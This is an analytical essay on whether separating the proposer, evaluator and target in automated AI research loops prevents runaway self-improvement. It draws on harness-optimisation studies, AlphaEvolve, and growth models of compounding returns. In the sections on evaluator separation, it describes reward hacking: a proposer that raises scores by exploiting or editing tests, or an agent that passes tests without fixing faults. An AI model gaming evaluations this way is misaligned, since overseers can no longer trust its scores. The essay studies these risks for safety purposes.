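# Does separating proposer and evaluator systems contain automated AI research loops?

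## The claim that splitting the roles contains the loop

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. It usually runs as a loop. One system proposes a change to an AI system, a computer runs the changed version on a set of tasks, a test scores the outcome, and the change stays if the score rises. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write code, now propose the changes, and AI companies already give them part of the research that staff used to do.

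Automated AI research loops revive an old worry that AI improvement might feed on itself and outrun the people who started it. A reassuring reply is that if the AI that proposes and judges the changes only ever works on a different AI, it gets no better at proposing and judging, so the process should stay within bounds. This reply concerns both how fast capability grows and where the changes lead, and answering one question does not settle the other.

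### One round of the loop

A coding agent, for example, repairs software, given a description of a fault and the code that contains it. It is built around a language model, whose weights (the numbers that training has set, which hold what the model has learnt) turn input text into output text. The harness is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. As *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes it, before each step the harness selects the text the model will see, supplies the tools and determines whether the run may continue. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

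*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with a very simple harness. The agent runs shell commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and finishes by printing its repair after a fixed submission command. This agent is the target, the AI system that the loop changes.

The proposer, the system that suggests changes, is a coding agent too. It can read the current harness, the records of the target's attempts, the correct repairs for the practice tasks, the output of earlier candidates and its own notes from previous rounds. It uses these to write a new version of the harness, which might, for instance, inspect a repair and send back comments before accepting it. The model inside the target and its settings stay the same across all candidates.

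Next the new version attempts the tasks. The evaluator, which is a system or test, scores the attempts and so decides whether the loop keeps the new version. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule. It divides the tasks into a held-in group, whose records the proposer may learn from, and a held-out group, whose records the proposer never sees. An edit survives only if the pass rate rises in at least one group and falls in neither. Surviving edits go into the next harness, and the rest go into a log. The held-out records are hidden because a proposer that had the correct repairs could write them into the harness, and the score on those tasks would jump even though the agent had become no better at repairing anything.

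*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete history of one run. The target answers questions about business documents, but the procedure is the same. Claude Opus 5, the proposer, rewrote a harness of about 130 lines around another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its first change made the harness try each question three times in parallel and merge the answers. Later changes recovered garbled tool calls, added a cheat sheet for reading tables and made the final answering step more robust. The last three changes only raised the number of parallel attempts, to four, five and six. Averaged over three runs with this pairing, the proposer closed 67 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, raising the target's score from 0.34 to roughly 0.78. The target model's weights did not change, so all of the gain came from the harness.

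The same benchmark separates its parts unusually clearly. The proposer can write only to the target's harness. It can read the practice tasks and the results but not modify them, and the final test tasks stay on a server until it has nominated a finished candidate. The software enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the proposer following instructions. The proposer and evaluator together form the improver, and a loop whose improver and target are different systems is called a split loop.

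### Where the intuition comes from

The worry about runaway improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. For each generation of machines to be better at design than the one that made it, more intelligence has to bring more skill at designing intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of definitions from Good onward.

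The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea more precise in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky reserves the word "recursion" for what happens when an AI gets the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. An AI that writes a chess program on request does not change how it thinks. If it is instead asked to design a better method of storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses, it can install the new method. It will then approach its next problem, including how to improve itself further, with a better memory.

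Yudkowsky's example is a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum each year, so the total *y* after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns returns that depend on what has already accumulated, so *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. With a $100 bond that pays 10 per cent, the first investor collects $300 in interest over thirty years, while the second investor's holding grows to about $1,745. The bond is the same in both cases, and the results differ because the second investor puts the output back into the input.

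Yudkowsky did not claim that every closed loop takes off. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) might rewrite itself once, gain 50 per cent in speed and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a closed loop either to level off like these or to improve explosively, and thought outcomes in between were unlikely. In the same post, he interpreted history in these terms. Natural selection, a process of roughly constant power, improved brains at a linear or slightly accelerating pace. Human brains then stayed about the same, but human knowledge and technology grew exponentially or faster, because knowledge helped people find more knowledge.

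Later writers kept the contrast. LessWrong's reference entry *recursive self improvement* says that an agent that improves itself gets a linear succession of improvements, while one that improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated optimisation as recursive self-improvement only if the gains increase the capacity for later gains. By that standard, it finds, existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. Other recent definitions put less weight on a single system that edits itself. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham also quotes, describe an AI that designs and develops "its own successor", and Clark adds a more prosaic version in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and compounds.

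*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) compares its single-agent design with a two-agent one, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). In ADAS, a "meta-agent" writes changes to a target agent, which does the tasks. Robeyns and colleagues call ADAS "not self-improving" because the meta-agent improves the target but never itself. Both designs keep an archive of earlier agents with their benchmark results, but in the newer design the best agent in the archive becomes the next meta-agent. The benchmark score counts for half of an agent's ranking, and cost and running time count for a quarter each. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would lead to better edits later on, "hopefully compounding".

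Their agent, which belongs to the same family as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved from solving 17 per cent of a set of 50 software repair tasks to 53 per cent at its best, over 15 rounds that cost about $7,000. The score fluctuated, from 47 per cent in round 9 to 27 per cent in round 13 and 53 per cent in round 14. This is good evidence that an agent can usefully edit its own code, but not that the gains came faster as the editor improved. On two sets of mathematics and science questions, the agent hardly improved.

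Robeyns and colleagues also do not conclude that a two-agent design is safe. Their remarks on safety concern human oversight, safety tests that an agent would have to pass before becoming the next meta-agent, and the higher risk they expect once a system changes its weights as well as its harness. Even if a two-agent design is not self-improving, concluding that it cannot run away requires further premises.

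### The argument

Set out in full, the intuition runs as follows.

1. A loop runs away only if its gains raise the ability that produces further gains.
2. In a split loop only the target changes.
3. An improver of constant ability can make only limited gains.
4. An evaluator that the target cannot alter keeps the direction of change fixed.

Therefore a split loop is contained.

The conclusion that the loop is contained means that its capability does not compound and its direction does not drift, even if no person steps in to stop it. Capability compounds when each gain raises the rate of later gains, as with the reinvested interest. Direction drifts when what the loop selects for moves away from what its designers wanted. Either can happen without the other. A loop might add the same small gain every round while turning a coding agent into one that passes its tests without fixing the fault.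 Another might compound and still go exactly where its designers intended.

Premise 1 restates Yudkowsky's bond as a condition that feedback is necessary for a runaway. It leaves open whether feedback is sufficient, so the compiler that improves itself once and then stops is not a counterexample. Premise 2 is that a split loop does not meet this condition, meaning it has no return path, a route by which a gain in the target makes the improver more capable.

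Without premise 3 the argument would have a gap, because a loop that cannot compound might still run for a very long time. "Limited" can mean that the gains per round do not grow, so the total rises at most linearly, or, more strongly, that the gains run out altogether. The weaker reading is enough for containment. Constant ability, however, has to mean more than constant weights. The proposer in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* adds to its notes after every round, so it has more to work with at the end than at the start, although nobody has retrained it. In Yudkowsky's history, knowledge likewise grew while brains stayed the same.

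The argument about direction depends entirely on premise 4. The idea behind it is that the standard of measurement stays fixed while the thing it measures changes. The purest case is an anchor, a source of correct answers that the loop cannot change, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or labels that people wrote beforehand and held back.

### Two kinds of separation

"Separate systems" can mean two different arrangements. In one, the improver is separate from the target, so whatever proposes and scores the changes is not the thing being changed. In the other, the proposer is separate from the evaluator within the improver, so the system that writes a change does not also score it. Existing loops combine these arrangements in different ways.

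| Loop | What proposes the changes | What scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Ursekar and colleagues | An agent other than the target | A fixed verifier that the proposer cannot edit |
| Lee and colleagues, coding experiment | An agent other than the target | A fixed benchmark, with the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score |
| Zhang and colleagues | The target itself, running under its current harness | A fixed evaluator, partly on held-out tasks |
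| Robeyns and colleagues | The best version of the target so far | Four benchmarks, two of which the agent curated at its developers' prompting |

In another possible setup, an outside model both writes the changes to a target and grades them. The improver is then wholly separate from the target, but the proposer and the evaluator are the same model.

Premises 2 and 3 concern the separation of improver from target, which depends on whether the improver gains anything from the loop. Splitting the improver's work among several models does not create this separation, and neither does a strict, independent evaluator. Zhang and colleagues hold their evaluator fixed and hide some of the tasks from the proposer, but the proposer runs under the harness it has just improved, so each accepted edit changes the system that will write the next one.

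Premise 4 depends on both separations, although its wording mentions only the target. Separating improver from target prevents the target from accessing the scoring code and giving itself a pass. But the proposer has at least as good an opportunity to inflate the score. It writes the changes, sees the scores, and in many designs has the task of raising them. If it could also edit the test, it could raise the score by making the test easier. Even a proposer that cannot edit the test may find changes that exploit the test's weaknesses. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

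Designers sometimes want to change the evaluator because tests become outdated or turn out to contain errors. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a broader paper on such loops, describes a procedure for this. Each candidate competes against a frozen copy of its predecessor under the same random seeds and budget, and any change to the evaluator must pass a separate set of tests, so that more lenient scoring alone cannot count as progress.

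## What counts as separate

Premise 2 is that only the target changes in a split loop. Whether that is true of a particular loop depends on what makes the improver and the target separate systems, and the word "separate" is used broadly. Two copies of one model with different instructions often count as separate agents, and so do two models from rival companies that share nothing except the task.

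### Seven ways to differ

| What differs | Meaning | A pair that differs in little else |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Each run has its own working text, which the other run does not see | Two copies of an agent that start from the same instructions |
| Prompt and role | The instructions assign different jobs | One model that writes a plan and then criticises it in the same conversation |
| Harness code | Different programs surround the model | One model in two harnesses, one of which tries each question once and the other three times |
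| Weights | The numbers learnt in training differ | A model before and after a further round of training |
| Training lineage | The models have no common ancestor, and neither learnt from the other's output | Two companies' models in the same harness with the same instructions |
| Objective | Training or instructions reward different results | One model that earns reward for hard questions as examiner and for right answers as candidate |
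| Write access | Permission to change the other system | Two identical copies, only one of which may edit the other's harness |

A few of these kinds of separation imply others. Models of different lineage have different weights, and models with different weights need separate runs. Apart from these cases, any of the seven can hold without the others.

Harness and weights, for instance, can each differ while the other stays the same. The sixfold performance gap between harnesses around one model came from running the same weights in different code. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), a harness evolved with one model then runs unchanged with two cheaper ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Lineage and objective can also vary separately, as in two systems that Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare with their own in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. In SIA, a Claude model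 edits the harness of an open model from OpenAI and starts updates to its weights, so the lineages differ, but both models work towards the same test results. Multi-Agent Evolve trains a single set of weights to set questions, answer them and judge the answers.

Write access concerns what one system can do to another, whereas the other six only compare the two. *SkillEvolver* (2026) depends almost entirely on write access. An agent such as Claude Code follows a skill, which is a file of instructions, for writing further skills for particular tasks. The agent stays fixed, and its job is to write another skill, not to modify itself.

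Even write access is too narrow for premise 2, since it covers only direct edits. A system with no permission to edit another can still make it more capable, for example by producing text that the other system later trains on.

### The arrow test

A diagram is a better test of separation than a list of differences. It includes the proposer, the evaluator, the target, and anything else they write to or depend on, such as notes, stores of training data, chips and people. An arrow runs from each item to every item that it changes or makes more capable. The improver has an arrow to the target because changing the target is its job. A return path is a chain of arrows from the target back to the proposer or the evaluator, which forms a cycle with the improver's arrow. Premise 2 is true of a loop only if the diagram has no such cycle.

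The diagram should have an arrow from the target back to the improver only if the loop makes the improver better at improving. Every proposer reads the target's results, so if reading alone counted, no loop would pass. A proposer may discover that a target garbles its tool calls, but that information may be of no use once work on that target is done. One way to check is to give the improver a target it has never seen and compare its performance with that of a copy saved at the start of the loop. If the two do equally well, the loop has not made the improver better at improving.

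*FreeEvolve* comes close to this check. Its loop uses completed evolution runs to learn a skill for evolving worker agents. Each version of the skill then starts from the same fresh worker with the same budget. The version learnt from past runs beat the original by 6.9 points on average. In every environment, it also beat a version that a language model had rewritten without seeing any results, so the workers' results, and not just the rewriting, had made the improver better. However, skills learnt in a single environment transferred unevenly and lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

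A full return path also requires that a better target leave the improver better off than a worse one would. The diagram shows where this could happen but not how strong the effects would be, and the speed of growth depends on their strength.

### One model in every role

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one frozen model, Google's Gemma-4 31B, for every role. The model attempts the tasks and, under five further sets of instructions, diagnoses failures, looks up similar past cases, decides how many edits to try, proposes them and writes them to disk. The only thing that changes is the task skill, a text file of instructions for the agent on how to do the tasks. An edited skill can become the parent of later ones only if it scores higher on a validation set than the skill it came from.

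With the five sets of instructions fixed, this loop has no return path. The improver and the target share the same weights, but those weights never change, and improvements in the task skill do not change the instructions for diagnosing and editing. The arrangement satisfies premise 2, although it would not count as separate if separation required separate models.

Wang and colleagues then add a slower loop. After every two rounds, the same five-part procedure reads a record of how much its recent edits helped and rewrites its own five instruction files. The target's progress now affects the improver, still without any change to model weights.

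The designers built the return path, but it is hard to say how much capability travels along it, and the evidence that it helps is weak. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of document questions, accuracy on held-out questions was 31.8 per cent with no skill, 48.9 per cent with the fast loop alone and 55.3 per cent with both loops. On SealQA, another question benchmark, the slow loop appeared to add 8 points. Wang and colleagues credit the slow loop's gains to the rewritten instructions, but their fast-loop baseline also had only one edit per round and no access to other branches of the search. The number of edits seems to matter a great deal, because the full system's score on OfficeQA fell to 35.6 per cent without the component that sets it. In another run, with six rounds instead of five and three rewrites of the instructions instead of two, the full system scored 48.9 per cent, the same as the baseline.

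The shared model was harmless in the fast loop because its weights were frozen, but Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, the method of Lee, Xu and colleagues, updates them. A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, proposes a workflow, a plan for dividing a research task among copies of itself. The copies carry out the plan, and the model judges whether the result beats the best so far. Only the workflow changes during these steps. The model then runs the best workflow for each task 18 times, ranks the results and trains on the highest-ranked runs. In the next cycle, the trained model proposes the workflows, carries them out and judges the results.

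The model was trained only on examples of solving tasks, but it also got better at proposing and judging workflows. Before training, its verdicts agreed with those of two stronger outside models 73 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 91 per cent after one cycle and 93 per cent after two. To test the proposer by itself, Lee, Xu and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows that the trained model had written. These beat the original model's own workflows in 64 per cent of comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference must come from the workflows, which makes this about as direct a measurement of a return path as the literature offers.

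Different roles and objectives therefore give no protection once training changes the weights that the roles share. The experiment provides weaker evidence about compounding. Outside models judged the first trained model better than the original 54 per cent of the time, and the second better than the first 61 per cent of the time. A rising win rate is consistent with compounding, but this one rests on two steps and three test tasks, and Lee, Xu and colleagues leave faster gains per cycle to future work. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.3 to 35.2, about as much as scores varied between trials, so the improvement was not general.

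### Routes through other systems

Suppose model A may edit only model B, and B may edit only A. Both obey a rule against self-modification, and each half, viewed alone, looks like a properly split loop. But each model can still improve itself indirectly through the other. If A makes B a better editor, A benefits the next time B edits it. Adding more models to the ring makes this route longer but doesn't remove it.

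The exception is a cycle in which A improves only B's chess, and chess has no bearing on how well B edits. The diagram then shows a cycle, but no improvement passes around it. Drawing the arrows between abilities is therefore safer than drawing them between whole systems. But assuming that two abilities are unconnected is risky, given that Qwen became a better judge by training on runs in which it did no judging.

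A target that cannot edit anything may still influence the improver through stored data. For example, a company might archive a coding agent's repairs, keep those that passed their tests, and later include them in the training data for the proposer's model. The repairs could then affect the proposer, even if months passed before the training. HELIX, another system in the comparison by Lee, Xu and colleagues, exports verified records for later model updates, but the reported experiment stops before any model trains on them, so the records do not yet affect the improver.

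An experiment by Lee, Xu and colleagues gives some evidence that a better target can produce a better improver by this route. They trained copies of the same model on either multi-agent or single-agent runs. Outside judges preferred the results of the multi-agent runs 85 per cent of the time. The copy trained on multi-agent runs then beat the original model in 68 per cent of judgements, against 64 per cent for the copy trained on single-agent runs, and it needed 31 per cent fewer training tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). This is what one would expect if better work made better training data, but the two kinds of runs also differed in form, so quality may not be the whole explanation.

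### AlphaEvolve

The longest return path with published figures runs through software and hardware. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind coding agent in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that runs directly on an AI chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. It could not alter the multiplication, so the results stayed correct. The tests scored each rule by the kernel's running time on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes collected from users guided the search, and the other half tested the finished rule.

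The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues write that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, "optimizes its own training process". Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also lists the models underlying AlphaEvolve among those whose training became more efficient. Gemini helped produce the block-size rule, the rule sped up the training of a later Gemini, and that training contributed to a later AlphaEvolve. The loop edited a short piece of code with no intelligence of its own. This code was separate from the improver by every entry in the table, but the improver still benefited from the change.

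If Google spent the saved time on more training, each run would be about 1 per cent longer, which would improve a model only a little. The saving in staff time may matter more, because optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, but Novikov and colleagues add that tools used later in the design process independently caught the same improvement.

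A year later, the route had widened. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The agent also found better rules for managing a cache, a small fast memory, in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Chief scientist Jeff Dean spoke of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update gives no figure for how much any of this speeds up Gemini's training, so the strength of the return path in 2026 is unknown.

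Similar work can have no return path at all. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that writes kernels for training and running recommendation models, which choose the advertisements people see. Faster recommendation models do not make the agent's language model better at writing kernels. Since July 2026 Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its own large models, a gain that stays with Klarna. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that customers decide which parts of their program the service may rewrite, run the scoring script on their own machines and send back the scores. This strictly separates write access. If Google's engineers adopted the same precautions when optimising Gemini's kernels, the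 return path would remain, because it begins where the faster code goes into use.

### People on the path

An engineer who saw that repeated attempts helped the target in the business-documents run might add repeated attempts to the proposer's harness. The improvement would then pass from the target to the proposer through the engineer, even though no software had permission to make that change.

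An engineer who installs a supplier's latest model every quarter also makes the improver more capable, but that upgrade would have come even if the target had not improved. The diagram therefore has an arrow into the improver but none from the target to the upgrade. The improver's ability is then not constant, which is a problem for premise 3, but the loop is not causing the improver's gains.

A person on a return path can block it, which may be a valuable safeguard in practice. But this doesn't show that separation contains the loop, because containment has to hold without anyone stepping in. Most loops at AI companies have people on the return path, since people decide when to train a new model and what to train it on.

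### The "self" in self-improvement

A July 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), classifies loops differently. It sorts 1,250 papers by what the loop improves and how closed the loop is. Of these, 393 concern a system's behaviour in deployment, including its harness, 340 concern training, 318 the evaluator and 139 the research process itself. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The survey distinguishes three levels of closure: a person reviews each change, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or the system applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group.

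Neither axis shows whether a system has a return path. *MetaSkill-Evolve* would be in the same cell with its slow loop on or off. Human review doesn't remove a return path either, since AlphaEvolve's circuit change still went into an upcoming chip after TPU designers checked it. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that a system that improved its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear in three cells, with nothing to show that these were stages in one development. They also warn that outsiders see only the industrial practice that companies choose to publish, which suggests that return paths through private training data and chips are the easiest to miss.

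The survey mainly distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that also change the criteria for improvement. AlphaEvolve's work on the kernel belongs to the first group, since running time on a real chip is hard to dispute. But that work still has a return path, so a fixed evaluator is not evidence that capability cannot compound.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, and argues that where people draw a system's boundaries affects how well they understand what it can do. The diagram suggests that the self is everything on the cycle. In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, it consists of the task skill, the record of its progress and the five instruction files that the model rewrites, while the frozen weights contribute from outside. In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision,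 it includes the weights. In AlphaEvolve, it includes Gemini, the code that trains Gemini, the chips and the people who start the next training run, which makes it closer to a company than to a model. A split loop without a return path has no self in this sense, even if one model plays every role.

Salvaggio doubts that such cycles will amplify anything useful. Most agents today are copies with the same training, and on this view a closed loop of them mostly recirculates noise, like a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker.

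## When two linked systems compound: a simple growth model

A small growth model can assign a strength to each arrow in the diagram. It tests premise 1, that a loop runs away only if its gains raise the ability that produces further gains. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are calculated, not measured from a real loop.

### A straight line or an exponential

Let *a* be the improver's ability and *b* the target's. In each round the improver adds *αa* to the target, so a better improver adds more. The return path adds *βb* to the improver:

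next *a* = *a* + *βb*

next *b* = *b* + *αa*

If β is zero, *a* never changes, so the target's ability *b* rises by the same amount every round, like the savings of Yudkowsky's investor who doesn't buy more bonds. Regular upgrades from an outside supplier would make *b* grow faster and faster, but only while the upgrades continued. If they raised *a* by a fixed amount each round, *b* would grow roughly as the square of the number of rounds.

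A loop that does not compound may still run too fast for anyone to supervise. In a 2026 essay on the mathematics of intelligence explosions, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that AI research running ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the growth curve kept its shape.

Now let β be above zero. The easiest way to see what happens is to follow a weighted total of the two abilities, *s* = √α·*a* + √β·*b*. Putting the two rules into it gives

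next *s* = √α·*a* + √α·*βb* + √β·*b* + √β·*αa* = (1 + √(αβ))·*s*

so the total grows by exactly the same factor every round. The difference √α·*a* − √β·*b* is multiplied by only 1 − √(αβ) each round, and it soon becomes negligible beside the total. From then on *a* and *b* each grow by a factor very close to 1 + √(αβ). The square root appears because a gain has to pass along both arrows to get back to where it started, so the growth rate is an average (the geometric mean) of the two strengths.

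The table starts both systems at 1, fixes α at 0.1 and gives the target's ability for three strengths of return path.

| Rounds | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 117 |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | about 13,800 |
| 200 | 21 | 40 | about 190 million |
| 500 | 51 | 796 | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

With β at 0.1, both systems grow by 10 per cent a round and double about every seven rounds. Cutting β a hundredfold, to 0.001, cuts the eventual growth rate only tenfold, to 1 per cent a round, so the systems double about every 70 rounds. Growth therefore still compounds when the return path is weak, but more slowly.

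Over the first 50 rounds, though, the weak path has almost no visible effect. The target reaches 6.3 instead of 6.0, and real scores, such as those of Robeyns and colleagues' self-editing agent, fluctuate far too much to reveal such a gap. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. A loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Fast progress can also come from plenty of staff and chips, without any self-amplification.

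How much a weak path matters in practice depends on how long a round takes. Seventy rounds take ten weeks if each round takes a day, but 140 years if the return path runs through a new generation of chips every two years. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for redesigning a harness, through months, for improving the main stage of a model's training, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

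Longer rings follow the same rule. If A improves B, B improves C and C improves A, with strengths 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001, the growth rate is the cube root of their product, about 2.2 per cent a round. The weak link slows growth less in this ring than it did in the pair.

The result for any β above zero assumes that gains last. Some may not. For example, tricks in a harness may stop working when the model inside it changes. If both systems lose a fraction δ of their ability each round, they grow only when √(αβ) is greater than δ. A loss of 1 per cent a round would cancel the growth in the table's middle column.

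### Changing returns

So far a target twice as good has given the improver twice as much. Returns need not be so regular. Suppose instead that *a* grows at the rate *b^p* and *b* at the rate *a^q*, with time now running continuously to make the algebra easier:

*da/dt = b^p*, *db/dt = a^q*

An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. If *q* is 0.6, doubling the improver's ability raises the target's growth rate by only about 50%.

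Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives *a^q da = b^p db*. Integrating both sides gives

*a^(q+1)/(q+1) = b^(p+1)/(p+1)* + a constant

As the abilities grow, the constant stops mattering, and *a* becomes proportional to *b* raised to the power *(p+1)/(q+1)*. Substituting this into the equation for the target leaves an equation in *b* alone:

*db/dt* is proportional to *b^s*, where *s = q(p+1)/(q+1)*

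The time that *b* needs to double is then proportional to *b^(1−s)*. If *s* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *s* is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. If *s* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. The times then add up to a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2, and *b* becomes infinite at a definite date. The condition *s* > 1 means *q(p+1) > q+1*, and subtracting *q* from both sides leaves

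*pq* > 1

If *p* = 2 and *q* = 0.6, the target's side has diminishing returns, but the product *pq* is 1.2 and *s* is 1.125. Each doubling of the target then takes about 92 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about twelve years.

A single system that improves itself at the rate *a^p* explodes only if *p* is above 1. With an exponent of 0.6, it grows only as time to the power 2.5. In a pair, strong returns in one system can make up for weak returns in the other, so someone who examined only the system with diminishing returns would wrongly conclude that the loop was safe. Multiplying either rate by a very small constant β delays any explosion but does not prevent it.

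Below the threshold, the return path still speeds up growth. With *p* and *q* both at 0.5, the target grows as the square of time. So feedback alone is not enough for runaway growth in this model.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The equations above also assume that the target is equally easy to improve at every level. Growth economists usually assume that research gets harder, following a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* the research effort, the proportional growth rate of *A* in this model is

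*R^λ / A^h*

The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent *h* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed research staff, growth slows as *A* rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: deleting duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

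Automation changes this because increasing *A* can increase *R*. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *A* measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A^(λ−h)*. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than *h*, or equivalently if *r* = λ/*h* exceeds 1. The ratio *r* is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

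Premise 1 has a possible exception. If ideas got easier to find, so that *h* was negative, growth would explode with a fixed research staff. A fixed improver could then produce a runaway with no return path, because the target's own gains would make it easier to improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this case "fairly implausible", since it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves.

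The two-system model can include rising difficulty in the same way. If the proportional growth rate of *a* is *b^p/a^h* and that of *b* is *a^q/b^k*, the earlier algebra shows that the pair explodes when *pq > hk*, or equivalently when the product of its two returns to research, *(p/h)(q/k)*, exceeds 1. The simpler model is the case where *h* and *k* both equal 1. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 0.6, raising both *h* and *k* to 1.1 stops the explosion, because *hk* becomes 1.21 and *pq* is only 1.2.

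Burtsev's model covers any number of research groups and arrives at the same threshold. For each pair of groups, it divides how much a gain in one raises the other's research productivity by how fast the receiving group's problems get harder. A network can amplify gains even if no member would do so alone. In a fully split loop, neither system improves itself, so only the two ratios for their effects on each other matter. The loop crosses Burtsev's threshold if the square root of the product of those ratios exceeds 1.

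### Estimates of the return to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) give the best-known application of this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask whether AI systems that can do all of AI research could produce runaway progress on existing hardware by improving software, which includes network designs, training methods, data and harnesses. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

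Researchers usually estimate *r* from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that returns look strong enough for an explosion if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

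Tadepalli lists this figure alongside earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), one for computer vision by Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and two by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of *r* | Range |
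|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because they think the data are weak and the models misspecified. All these figures treat AI research as one system, so they don't give separate returns for an improver and a target. They do suggest that it might not take much for a pair to compound. If one side had the return estimated for chess, 0.83, the other would need only about 1.2.

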